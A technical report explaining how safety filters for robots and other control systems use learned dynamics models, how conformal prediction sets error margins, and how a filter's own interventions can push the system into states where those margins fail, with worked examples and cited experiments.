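# When a safety filter drives a system into states its learned model has not seen

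## What a safety filter is and what its guarantee assumes

A safety filter is a component of a control system that checks the actions another controller proposes and changes or replaces any that it predicts would lead to danger. Engineers add one when the main controller does its task well but nobody can guarantee its safety, such as a neural network that learned by trial and error or a person with a joystick. One example is the automatic system that pulls a fighter aircraft up when its pilot is about to fly into the ground. To predict danger, the filter needs a model of how the machine responds to an action. Engineers can sometimes write this model as a few equations from physics. Otherwise, they fit a model to recorded data, and the safety guarantee then depends on how well the fitted model predicts in the states the machine actually reaches.

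A safety filter supervises a nominal controller, which pursues the task and has no safety guarantee. In each control cycle, usually many times a second, the nominal controller proposes an action and the filter predicts its outcome. If the predicted outcome is safe, the action goes through unchanged. If not, the filter alters the action or hands over to a fallback policy, a controller whose only job is to keep the machine safe. An intervention is a time step at which the filter changes or replaces the nominal action.

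*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, proves a general result about this loop. If the fallback policy can keep the system safe from its starting state, and the filter blocks any action after which the fallback could no longer do so, then the system stays safe for all time, whatever the nominal controller proposes. The fallback may never run, since the filter only has to preserve the option of using it.

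This report uses a wheeled robot driving towards an obstacle as its example throughout. If the robot travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 1 m to stop. At 0.8 m from the obstacle, it has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a collision. A safe set is a set of states within which some controller can keep the system indefinitely, so it is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Filters differ mostly in how they describe the safe set and what they do near its edge.

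### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function h of the state x that is non-negative inside the safe set and negative outside it. If we ignore the robot's momentum for now, it moves at whatever speed u the controller commands. We can then define h as the robot's distance to the obstacle minus a clearance of half a metre. The filter lets h shrink no faster than the rate γh, where γ is a positive number that the designer picks. The robot's maximum approach speed therefore falls as it nears the clearance line and is zero at the line.

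How fast h really changes depends on the true dynamics f(x,u), which nobody knows exactly. The filter has a learned dynamics model f̂(x,u), fitted to data, and the difference e(x,u) = f(x,u) − f̂(x,u) is the model error. To allow for it, the filter tightens its condition by a margin r. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, write the tightened condition as

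⟨∇h(x), f̂(x,u)⟩ + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ r

The inner product on the left is the rate at which h would change if the model were exactly right. The right-hand side demands a surplus, and a larger one where h is steep, because there an error of a given size moves h further. Many actions may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one nearest to the nominal action:

minimise ½‖u − u_nom(x)‖² over the available actions u, subject to the condition above.

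If the model is affine in the action (a term that does not involve u, plus a matrix times u) and the limits on the action are linear, this is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve within a control cycle. For the robot, it reduces to a speed limit. The model predicts that h falls at rate u, so the condition is u ≤ γh − r. With γ = 1 per second, r = 0.2 m/s and a nominal speed of 1 m/s, the filter does nothing until h falls to 1.2 m. It then slows the robot steadily, and if the model is right, the robot never gets closer to the line than 0.2 m.

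The guarantee assumes a valid h, meaning that every state in the safe set has an allowed action. There is no universal method for finding one. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried two standard hand constructions on a simulated car with known equations of motion, and the resulting filters reached safety rates of only 68 and 86 per cent. One construction accounted only for the edge of the track. The other combined several constraints in a way that no longer guaranteed a valid barrier function. A filter with an invalid h can therefore fail even with a good margin and no model error.

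### Predictive filters

With momentum included again, the robot is moving at 2 m/s, needs 1 m to stop, and has a control cycle of 0.1 s. At 1.3 m from the obstacle, the nominal controller proposes continuing at the same speed. The filter passes the action because it would leave 1.1 m, which is enough to stop. One cycle later, the same proposal would leave only 0.9 m, so the filter rejects it and brakes. If the model is right, the robot stops in time, because the filter checked one cycle earlier that it could brake from 1.1 m.

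*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) turns this reasoning into an optimisation problem that works without a hand-made braking rule. At each time step, the filter searches for a sequence of N actions whose first action is as close as possible to the nominal one. The predicted states must satisfy every constraint, and the last must lie in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the robot, this could be standing still. If the search succeeds, the filter applies the first action of the plan. If it fails, the filter solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter. This problem has a solution because the unused part of the last successful plan still leads to the terminal set. When the plan runs out, the terminal controller takes over.

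With an imperfect model, the real states drift away from the planned ones, so the plan must keep a margin inside the constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger shrink the constraints a little more at each step of the plan. The shrinking levels off because they assume that feedback can pull the system back towards the plan at a known rate. Even so, with the values they chose for a simulated pendulum and a plan of 20 steps, their formula shrinks the bounds at the final step to about 62 per cent of their original size. They also confine the plan to states and actions where the model's estimated uncertainty is small, which limits the margin the filter needs.

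A family of safety filter designs relies on a backup plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three of them (backup control barrier functions, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper) by the states in which each does not override the nominal controller.

### Latent safety filters

Both designs described so far require someone to define the danger as a function of positions and speeds. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm that must avoid spilling sweets from an open bag, which it sees only through two cameras. No one has a usable formula for this kind of spill. A person can tell from an image whether sweets are on the table, but by then it is too late to prevent the spill.

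Their filter rests on the safety value function, an older idea from control theory. Let ℓ(x) be a number that is negative when the system has failed and positive otherwise, and let f(x,u) now stand for the next state. The safety value function V satisfies

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x,u)) }

V(x) is therefore the lowest value of ℓ the system will reach from x onwards if it takes the best possible action at every step. If V is negative at a state where ℓ is still positive, the system has not failed yet but can no longer avoid failing, as with the robot at 0.8 m. Numerical solvers can compute V on a grid of states, but Wang and colleagues note that this works only up to about six dimensions, because the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

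Nakamura and colleagues compute an approximation of V inside a world model. This learned dynamics model compresses observations such as images into a latent state, a long vector of numbers, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. For the bag, they trained it on 1,300 recorded trajectories: 1,000 of random motion, 150 in which a demonstrator picked up the bag cleanly, and 150 in which sweets spilled. They labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier on the latent states to serve as ℓ. They then used reinforcement learning inside the world model to obtain both V and a fallback policy trained to choose the action with the highest V. The filter uses the world model to predict the latent state one step after the nominal action and evaluates V there. If V is above a threshold, the filter allows the action; otherwise, the fallback policy acts.

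The results are good, but they are not a guarantee. On a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, where an exact solution exists for comparison, the fallback policy kept the car safe from 240 of the 250 starting states where safety was possible. On the real arm, with 15 runs in each condition, the filter cut the share of runs with a spill by 63.6 per cent for a nominal policy that had learned from bad demonstrations. About a quarter of the filtered runs still lost at least one sweet. The threshold should in theory be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.3 on the arm. This serves part of the purpose of the margin r, but they chose the value by hand and did not base it on a bound on model error.

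### Why safety follows from the margin

For the barrier function the argument from margin to safety takes three lines. The true rate of change of h is the predicted rate plus the contribution of the model error:

ḣ = ⟨∇h, f̂⟩ + ⟨∇h, e⟩
 ≥ (‖∇h‖ r − γh) − ‖∇h‖ ‖e‖
 ≥ −γh, provided that ‖e‖ ≤ r.

The second line uses the filter's condition to bound the first term. It bounds the second using the fact that an inner product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths in size. Because h never falls faster than γ times its own value, h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−γt) h(x(0)). It can shrink towards zero but cannot cross it, so a robot that starts safe stays safe.

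The guarantee depends on ‖e‖ ≤ r. If the robot rolls towards the obstacle 0.2 m/s faster than commanded, the error is exactly as large as the margin allows. During the final approach, ḣ = −h, and the robot approaches the clearance line without crossing it. If it rolls 0.3 m/s too fast, ḣ = −h − 0.1, and it settles 10 cm past the line. The quadratic program still has a solution at every step, and nothing in it shows that anything is wrong.

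Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that the proof only requires the error to stay below r along the trajectory the system actually follows. This makes the approach practical, since hardly anyone can bound a learned model's error over every state and action. But it also means the guarantee depends on where the system goes. A margin that was ample on one set of routes may be too small on another, even with the same model and robot.

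The predictive filter has a similar guarantee. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, for any chosen tightening of the constraints, the filter keeps the system safe at the stated probability if the model error is small enough and a plan exists at the start. The latent filter has no such theorem. Nakamura and colleagues observe that even a perfectly solved value function would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

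### Setting the margin by split conformal prediction

The margin has to come from an error bound, which is a stated limit on the model error. Some bounds are certain if their assumptions hold, and others hold with a stated probability. Split conformal prediction is a popular way to get a probabilistic bound, and it makes no assumption about the form of the model or the shape of the error distribution. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) applies it to this problem.

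The method needs calibration data that was not used to train the model. The robot makes n calibration runs, and the designer records the largest model error in each. Each run gives one number because the safety proof needs the error bound to hold for the whole run. The designer also chooses α, the acceptable probability that the largest error in a new run exceeds the bound. The bound r is the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest of the n numbers, where the brackets mean rounding up.

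Suppose that nine runs gave these largest errors, in m/s and already sorted:

0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.13, 0.15, 0.18, 0.31

For α = 0.2, the rule gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, so r is the eighth smallest value, 0.18 m/s. For α = 0.1, it gives 9, and r rises to 0.31 m/s. For α = 0.05, it gives 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there is no tenth value, so the method returns an infinite bound, which is valid but uninformative. Hsu and Tsukamoto give the condition for a finite bound as n ≥ (1−α)/α, which requires at least 19 runs for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01.

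The reasoning behind the rule uses only the ranks of the errors. If the next run's error and the nine old ones are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution stays the same under any reordering, the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. It therefore falls among the lowest eight with probability 80 per cent. Independent runs with the same starting distribution, controller and robot satisfy this condition.

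The 80 per cent is the average coverage over many possible calibration sets, where coverage is the fraction of cases in which the actual error stays within the bound. Coverage varies from one set to the next. With nine runs, its standard deviation is about 12 percentage points by the formula that Hsu and Tsukamoto quote, so a builder with only one such set could easily get 70 or 90 per cent coverage. With 999 runs, the standard deviation is a little over one point.

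Collecting more calibration runs does not fix a failure of exchangeability. If the calibration runs come from a robot that drives in the middle of the corridor and the deployed robot spends its time beside obstacles, the ranks of the old errors guarantee nothing about the new ones. Wang and colleagues state that the guarantees from probabilistic checks on learned safety certificates are void under distribution shift. Weighted versions of conformal prediction relax the exchangeability requirement with some loss of coverage, and adaptive versions correct the bound as errors come in. A safety filter makes the requirement hard to meet because the margin affects how the robot drives, which in turn affects the errors used to set the margin.

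### Where model error comes from

A large error can have different causes that call for different remedies. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. If the robot has never driven on tiles, its model can only extrapolate to them, and an afternoon of driving on tiles would help. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system itself. If the wheels slip by a different amount each time at the same speed on the same floor, more runs will measure the spread more accurately but will not reduce it.

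Wabersich and Zeilinger's pendulum simulation shows epistemic uncertainty by itself. The true system is deterministic, so the only uncertainty is about its unknown parameters. They started the model with a little data from near the hanging position and updated it after each attempt to swing the pendulum up. The filter intervened less as the model improved, and after eight attempts the pendulum stood upright without having broken a constraint. More data would not have brought this improvement if the uncertainty had been aleatoric. A conformal bound measures total error without separating the two kinds of uncertainty, so a builder who finds r too large to be useful cannot tell from r alone whether collecting more data would help.

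For a filter that is already running, the more important distinction is whether an input lies inside the support of the training data, which is the region of states and actions that the data cover. An input outside it is unsupported, or out of distribution. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model for the simulated car on data that contained straight driving and left turns but no right turns. The filter then classed states as unsafe if the only escape was to the right, even though the car could turn right. This error was on the cautious side, but the method does not ensure that other errors will be.

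The robot's dynamics can also change. If a motor wears or someone puts a heavy box on the robot, the same command in the same place has a different result. A detector that compares inputs with the training data will miss this change because the input is still familiar. The change shows up in the prediction residual, the model error that the robot observes by comparing a prediction with what then happened. An unsupported input lacks data from the same spot, but after the dynamics change, such data may exist and be misleading. Hsu and colleagues combine wind, motor wear and modelling error into a single disturbance term, which is reasonable when the aim is a worst-case guarantee, since the filter must prevent collisions whatever their cause. Someone who has to repair the filter, however, needs to distinguish changed dynamics from unsupported inputs. An intervention sends the robot to other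 states with other commands, where the error function e(x,u) may take values that no calibration run recorded, even though the function itself has not changed.

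## How the filter's interventions change the data its model faces

Filter-induced shift is the change that a safety filter's interventions cause in the distribution of visited states and actions. For example, a robot using the same model in the same corridor produces different data with the filter on than with it off.

Suppose a builder calibrates the wheeled robot while it cruises at about 1 m/s, and finds that it never rolls more than 0.05 m/s faster than commanded. The builder sets r = 0.05 m/s and switches on the filter, which slows the robot near obstacles. At low speeds the motor is less precise, and the robot rolls up to 0.25 m/s too fast. With γ = 1 per second, the barrier value then follows ḣ = −(h − 0.05) − 0.25 = −h − 0.2, and the robot can end up 20 cm past the clearance line. The calibration was correct for cruising speed, but the filter commanded lower speeds that the calibration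 runs did not include.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a circular dependence. The margin determines the policy, which here means the combined rule that the filter and the nominal controller use to map states to actions. The policy determines the trajectories, and the trajectories determine the model error, which the builder needed to know to choose the margin. Correcting r starts the circle again. With a nominal speed of 1 m/s, the robot begins to slow 1.05 m from the line if r is 0.05 m/s, and 1.25 m from it if r is 0.25 m/s. Each new margin produces new trajectories that the old measurements do not describe.

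### How interventions lead away from the data

A filter's first intervention often applies an unfamiliar action in a familiar state, because the nominal controller reached that state by itself. If every recorded robot passed the 1.2 m mark at full speed, the data contain no slow command at that distance, and the model has to extrapolate to predict the effect of one. A check on the state alone will not detect this.

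Repeated interventions then carry the system into unfamiliar states. A robot that steers around an obstacle may end up on the tiles at the edge of the corridor, where its wheels slip, which may trigger further interventions. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two changes: the filter first alters the distribution of actions in a given state, and this alters the distribution of states. They add that it is generally impossible to match the distribution of states in advance, because it depends on the controller, the filter and the environment together.

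The effect was also tested on a real robot arm. The nominal controllers were two vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in the direct path. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in all 20 runs of every setting. With a control barrier function filter, it never did. But the filter reduced the successes of one model, π0.5, from 6 to 1 on the sponge task and from 9 to 1 on the drawer task. The other model, GR00T N1.5, dropped from 14 successes to 8 on the drawer task but rose from 7 to 8 on the sponge task.

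Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to states that the demonstrations cover poorly. Their best evidence is that, with the filter unchanged, π0.5 succeeded 13 times with the sponge and 15 times with the drawer when the additional 150 demonstrations for each task followed varied paths instead of the direct one. However, the learned component in this experiment is the nominal controller. The filter used measured distances, not a learned dynamics model whose error could grow. The same displacement might affect a dynamics model less, because an arm ten centimetres to the left responds to commands in much the same way, even if the right next movement is quite different.

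A fallback policy trained inside a learned model also favours actions whose safety value the model overestimates, because it picks the action with the highest predicted value V. Suppose ten actions are available and each leads to a state with a true value of −0.1, from which the system cannot avoid failure. If the errors in V are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the ten predictions will average about +0.05. The filter will then often treat the situation as safe even though failure is unavoidable. Having more actions to choose from or a better optimiser makes this worse.

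Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The training images never show the car entering one of them. When the world model predicts the outcome of actions that lead into this region, the predicted car jumps out again and lands somewhere safe. A value function trained on such predictions can rate driving into the region as harmless. *When World Models Lie* (2026) also describes how errors in the world model propagate into the learned value function. Nakamura and colleagues' car, whose data lacked right turns, had the opposite, pessimistic error. A pessimistic error reduces performance, but the fallback policy avoids the manoeuvre in question and so never relies on the error, whereas it does rely on optimistic errors.

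### Conformal robustness and the policy fixed in advance

Hsu and Tsukamoto set the margin with a method they call conformal robustness, which calibrates r only once. Their safety theorem covers a run of fixed length T. If the largest error in a new run is exchangeable with the largest errors from each of the calibration runs, the system stays in the safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α.

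In one of their simulations, a car tries to drive at 20 m/s behind another travelling at 15 m/s, and must stay at least one second's travel behind it. Calibration for five-second runs with α = 0.05 gave a margin of 0.102. In 30 test runs, the filter with this margin kept the car safe, while the same filter without a margin did not. This result is consistent with the promised 95 per cent but is only weak evidence for it, since a filter that failed in 9 per cent of runs would still have a 6 per cent chance of keeping the car safe in all 30.

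Hsu and Tsukamoto point out that the theorem does not require the same control input in every run. But if the calibration runs use the nominal controller and the new run uses the filter, the errors are exchangeable only when their distribution is the same under both, which the method does not guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore restate the result for a policy fixed in advance, which generates both the calibration runs and the new run. The proof then works, but it is hard to use because the fixed policy must already satisfy the barrier condition with margin r, and the builder can only compute r from runs under that policy.

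Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) made a similar assumption explicitly in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, which describes an earlier filter for keeping a robot from colliding with other moving agents, such as pedestrians. A neural network predicts where the other agents will go, conformal prediction puts a circle of uncertainty around each prediction, and the filter learns to keep the robot outside the circles. In simulation, this cut collisions by 80 per cent for one nominal controller. The safety guarantee relies on the assumption that the robot's actions do not change the distribution of the other agents' trajectories. Strawn and colleagues argued that this assumption holds approximately in many applications, and left a thorough treatment to future work.

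Pedestrians do react to the robot. Someone who sees it hang back may decide to cross in front of it. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) drop the assumption that pedestrians don't react, and call the effect endogenous distribution shift. A builder calibrates with a controller that ignores uncertainty and then deploys a more cautious one, and the other agents respond to the caution. Binny and Dixit connect this to performative prediction, the study of predictive models that influence the outcomes they predict. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2026) show that a single system with a wrong model can cause the same problem without any other agents.

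### A filter that makes a safe system unsafe

In the demonstration by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the state x is a single number, and the system is safe as long as x ≥ 0, so h(x) = x. The learned model, f̂ = u, predicts that x rises at the rate u the controller commands. The true dynamics are ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so a positive command makes x fall. The model error is the true rate minus the predicted rate, e = −(2 + x)u. Each run starts at a point drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and lasts T = 2 seconds. The other settings are α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5.

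During calibration, the nominal controller always commands u = −0.3. The true system then follows ẋ = 0.3(1 + x), which has the solution

x(t) = (1 + x(0)) e^(0.3t) − 1.

This rises throughout, so every run is safe. The size of the error is 0.3(2 + x), which rises as well, and each run therefore has its largest error at the end:

s = 0.3 × (1 + (1 + x(0)) e^0.6).

Across the possible starting points, s is uniformly distributed between 0.85 and 1.39. For α = 0.1, the margin r is the value that s stays below in 90 per cent of runs, which is about 1.34 and corresponds to x(0) = 0.9. This is the exact quantile, which a builder's estimate would approach as the number of calibration runs grew, so the failure that follows is not caused by a small sample.

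With this margin, the filter's condition is u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34. The allowed command nearest to the nominal one is

u = max(−0.3, 1.34 − 0.5x).

For x between 0 and 1, the second term is always the larger and lies between 0.84 and 1.34, so the filter overrides the nominal controller from the first instant of every run. If the model were right, this would be sensible, because a command of −0.3 would drive x below zero.

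The size of the error is now (2 + x)(1.34 − 0.5x), which equals 2.68 at x = 0 and 2.52 at x = 1. The curve is concave, so the error is at least 2.52 between these points, and every run exceeds the margin of 1.34 at time zero. The state obeys ẋ = −(1 + x)(1.34 − 0.5x), so x falls by at least 1.34 per second over the same range. A run that starts at x = 1 leaves the safe set after about 0.63 seconds, and all others leave sooner. Below zero, the filter increases u as x falls, which pushes x further down, towards −1.

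| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Command u, for x between 0 and 1 | −0.3 | 0.84 to 1.34 |
| Direction in which the model predicts x will move | down | up |
| Direction in which x moves | up | down |
| Largest error in a run | 0.85 to 1.39 | above 2.5 |
| Runs with an error above r = 1.34 | 10% | 100% |
| Runs that leave the safe set | none | all |

A larger margin would not help, because at x = 0 the filter commands u = r and the error there is 2r for any r. In this example, the margin itself causes the failure. Without it, the filter would command max(−0.3, −0.5x), which is never positive while x ≥ 0, so x would never fall. At first, the shift is entirely in the actions. The starting states are exactly those of the calibration runs, and the error exceeds r before the state has had time to change.

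Two features make the example extreme. The error grows in proportion to the command, so a filter that commands more than the nominal controller also causes larger errors. The model also has the wrong sign for the control effect, which is why the safety guarantee fails when the error bound is violated. If the true dynamics were ẋ = cu with c > 2, the error could still exceed r, but at x = 0 the filter would command u = r, x would rise, and the system would remain safe.

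A builder would probably notice that such a model is wrong, because during calibration it predicts that x will fall at 0.3 per second while x actually rises. The sizes of the errors don't show this, but a plot of the signed errors would show it immediately. The constant command also produces poor calibration data, because u never varies and the data therefore can't show what a different u would do.

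A model can also have the wrong sign in only some states. Pulling an aircraft's nose up increases lift until the wing stalls, and reduces it after that. A model fitted to gentle flight could have the right sign everywhere in its data and the wrong sign in the hard pull-up that a filter commands. Most cases will be milder than the example. In a maze simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a margin calibrated once lost coverage without causing a collision, and on a pendulum it held up well.

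Weighted conformal prediction, which Hsu and Tsukamoto suggest when exchangeability fails, gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new run. In the example above, no calibration run resembles the filtered ones, because their largest errors fall in separate ranges. The builder can give the old runs substantial weight, which reduces the guaranteed coverage to zero, or almost none, which makes the margin infinite.

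### Measuring the shift

A builder can measure how much a filter shifts the error by running the system with the filter on and off. The margin has to stay fixed during the test, because changing it changes the policy.

1. Draw starting states from the distribution expected in service. From each one, run the system once with the filter off and once with it on, using the same nominal controller and model.
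2. At each step, record the state, the proposed action, the action the system received and the next state. Compute the model error from the action the system received. If the proposed action goes into the model instead, the filter's own correction will look like model error.
3. Sort the errors into three groups: all steps with the filter off, intervened steps with the filter on, and the other steps with the filter on.
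4. Find the largest error in each filtered run and count the runs in which it exceeds r.

Comparing the groups helps locate the cause of the error. If the error is large on intervened steps and normal on the others, the unfamiliar actions are probably the cause, especially if the error is already large at the first intervention of a run. If it is also large on steps where the filter passed the nominal action through, the interventions have probably moved the system into states where the model predicts badly. For a learned fallback policy, the builder should also compare predicted with actual safety values, because the predictions will be too high on average if the policy exploits the model's errors.

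The sign of the error also matters for safety, because only the component that lowers h, the negative part of ⟨∇h, e⟩, brings the system closer to danger. An error that raises h can exceed r while the run stays safe, so counting collisions will usually understate how often the error bound fails. Comparisons like the one by Huang and colleagues usefully record collisions and task success, but these numbers do not show whether an error bound held.

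Sampling can miss short peaks in the error. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues correct for this by adding LΔt to the largest recorded error, where Δt is the time between samples and L is the fastest rate at which the error can change. If the error can change by at most 5 m/s each second and the robot samples every 0.01 seconds, the correction is 0.05 m/s.

The last step should count runs, not time steps, because the guarantee covers whole runs and the steps within a run depend on each other. If the runs are independent and a fraction p of them would exceed r in the long term, the probability of seeing no exceedance in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 for n = 200 gives p ≈ 0.015, so a builder who sees no exceedance in 200 runs can state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1.5 per cent. With 20 runs, the limit is about 14 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes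 about 3,000 runs with no exceedance. If 5 of the 200 runs exceed r, the limit rises to about 5 per cent, which is still acceptable if α is 0.1.

These limits apply to the average over the starting distribution, so they may not hold in rare situations. If 1 run in 100 passes through a narrow doorway where the error always exceeds r, there is about a 13 per cent chance that none of 200 runs will pass through it. A builder who suspects such a place should start extra runs near it and report them separately.

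Running the test on hardware can cause the damage the filter is meant to prevent. The unfiltered arm in Huang and colleagues' experiment hit the obstacle every time, which is acceptable for a tabletop obstacle but not for a person. The filtered runs can also be unsafe, as the example with x shows. Simulation is the obvious place to start, but it measures only the model's error against the simulator, not the difference between the simulator and the robot.

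For a mobile robot, the obstacle can exist only in software. The filter receives its position and intervenes as usual, but the floor is empty. The robot brakes and swerves with its real motors and tyres, so the model errors are real too, and crossing the clearance line does no harm. This does not work when the model must predict the contact itself, as with the bag of sweets.

An independent emergency stop, which must not rely on the learned model, limits the damage in other cases. It also cuts runs short, often just as the error is growing, so the builder should count a stopped run as an exceedance. For the unfiltered half, the builder can sometimes have the filter compute corrections without applying them. This shows where the filter would first intervene, but not what would happen afterwards.

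### When a filter keeps the system closer to its data

Some filters reduce the shift, depending largely on the type of correction they make. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) compared a control barrier function, which steers away from danger, with a filter that only brakes along the controller's intended path. The controllers were diffusion policies, trained on human demonstrations to generate short sequences of arm movements. In simulation, with an object moving across the table, they completed 91 per cent of their tasks without a filter, though not safely. When the filters had to prevent contact with a moving object, the policies completed 4 per cent with the control barrier function and 69 per cent with the braking filter.

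Staying on the path explains only part of this difference. A simpler version of the braking filter, which handled one action at a time instead of planning through the whole sequence, reached 41 per cent. Römer and colleagues also left velocity out of the controller's observations so that slowing the arm would not produce unfamiliar inputs. A learned dynamics model usually needs velocity to predict the next state, so hard braking can still give it inputs its training data does not cover, even on a well-known path.

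Whether a filter's corrections increase or reduce the model's error depends on how they compare with the recorded data. If a careful person drove the robot at 1 m/s to collect the data and the nominal controller tends to drive at 3 m/s, a filter that limits the speed brings the robot back to where the model is accurate. The error may then shrink, and the margin may be larger than necessary. If the data come from ordinary operation and the filter swerves or brakes at full force, the error will more likely grow, because such data usually contain few emergency maneuvers. Similarly, when the error grows with the size of the command, a filter tends to reduce the error if it makes commands smaller and increase it if it makes them larger. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter stays near its data by design, because it plans only through states and actions with low estimated uncertainty.

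A nominal controller that learned its task with the filter switched on may also need less correction. *SAFTER* (2026) tested navigation policies trained this way with their filters on and off. The policies still performed strongly without the filter on maps like those they had trained on, which suggests they had learned behaviour compatible with it. Fewer interventions mean a smaller shift overall, but they also leave few intervened steps in the logs, so the model may have the least data for the moments when the filter has to act.

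## Choosing an error bound that holds away from the training data

A margin set by split conformal prediction is a single number, and it holds only for runs like the calibration runs. A filter that takes the robot into new states needs a bound that varies with the state and action. Recorded data alone cannot provide one, because the error could take any value between two data points. Each bound in this section therefore adds an assumption about how the error varies between inputs, and the builder has to judge whether the real robot satisfies it.

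### Lipschitz bounds

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Let z stand for a state and action together, and z₁, z₂, … for the data points. If the model error e has Lipschitz constant L, then

‖e(z)‖ ≤ min over i of { ‖e(zᵢ)‖ + L‖z − zᵢ‖ }

Every data point gives a valid bound, so the filter can use the smallest one. Because L describes the model's error rather than the dynamics, a car can respond sharply to its steering wheel and still have a small L if the model predicts most of that response correctly.

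The robot in the corridor had an error of 0.05 m/s at its cruising speed of 1 m/s, and up to 0.25 m/s at low speeds. Suppose the error depends only on the commanded speed and L = 0.3, so changing the command by 1 m/s changes the error by at most 0.3 m/s. At a command of 0.2 m/s, the bound is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.29 m/s, which is above the real error even though the robot has never driven that slowly.

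The margin now depends on the action that the filter is choosing. With γ = 1 per second, the barrier condition for speeds up to 1 m/s becomes

u ≤ h − 0.05 − 0.3(1 − u), or u ≤ (h − 0.35)/0.7.

The robot starts to slow at h = 1.05 m and, if the model is right, stops 0.35 m from the clearance line. With L = 1.2, however, each 1 m/s reduction in speed adds 1.2 m/s to the error bound, so braking makes the condition harder to satisfy. Below h = 1.05 m, no command satisfies it. The builder then has to record slow driving, because a model that nobody has tested at low speed can't be used to show that braking is safe.

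A state and action can combine metres, radians and metres per second, so the builder has to choose a scale for each quantity before measuring distance. This choice affects the bound by changing both L and which data point is nearest. The bound is also harder to tighten in higher dimensions, because halving the typical distance to the nearest data point takes about 2^d times as much data in d dimensions. For a state and action with 12 numbers between them, that is roughly 4,000 times as much.

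### Trusted domains

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, built a planner around this bound. Its plans stay inside a trusted domain, which is the union of equal-sized balls around the training points, leaving out points where the model fits unusually badly. Inside the domain they use a uniform bound,

ε = L b + e_max,

where b is the largest distance from any point in the domain to its nearest training point, and e_max is the largest training error. In their one-dimensional illustration, a straight line approximates a curved function between −1 and 2. With L = 0.1919, b = 0.3633 and e_max = 0.1161, the bound is about 0.186. More than a third of it covers the gaps between data points, which the training error alone would have missed.

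The planner grows a tree of trajectories by trying random actions in the learned model. It keeps a new branch only if the planned states and actions lie inside the domain and at least ε from its edge, so that the real system cannot leave the domain. The branch must also stay at least ε from every obstacle. The planner also checks that at each step, according to the model, some correction would return the system to the plan by the next step. This prevents errors from accumulating, so the real system stays within ε of the plan throughout. However, the method needs at least as many control inputs as state variables, so it cannot be used for an ordinary car.

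Knuth and colleagues used their trusted-domain planner to make 500 plans around obstacles for a simulated quadrotor with six control inputs, and none led to a collision. When they used a planner without the domain checks, the quadrotor's largest deviation from the plan averaged 4.3 without feedback and 10.6 with it, compared with 0.003 for the trusted-domain planner with feedback. Feedback increased the deviation because it calculated corrections from a model that was wrong in the states the quadrotor reached outside the trusted domain.

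Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, remove the requirement on the number of inputs. They learn a feedback controller that pulls nearby trajectories together at a known rate, and they bound the model error at each point by the smallest of the bounds given by the data points. They use the rate and the error bound to compute a tube around the plan that should contain the real trajectory. When the controller corrects a deviation, its actions move away from the recorded ones, which raises the error bound and widens the tube. The tube stays narrow only if L is small compared with the rate at which trajectories converge.

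They tested this planner on a simulated car, a quadrotor and a rope that the controller dragged by one end. They also tried versions that used a simpler error bound or could leave the trusted domain. The table gives the number of runs in which the real trajectory left its tube.

| Error bound and where the plan may go | Car (50 runs) | Quadrotor (65 runs) | Rope (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound, inside the domain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
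| Lipschitz bound, anywhere | 43 | 65 | 9 |
| Average training error, inside the domain | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error, inside the domain | 0, but no plan in 19 | no plan in any run | 6 |

The second row matters most for a safety filter. The formula widens the bound with distance from the data, but the bound still failed in nearly every run that could leave the domain. Chou and colleagues had estimated the Lipschitz constant L inside the domain, and outside it the error grew faster than that estimate allowed. A Lipschitz bound therefore works well between data points but gives little protection once the system leaves the region where L was estimated.

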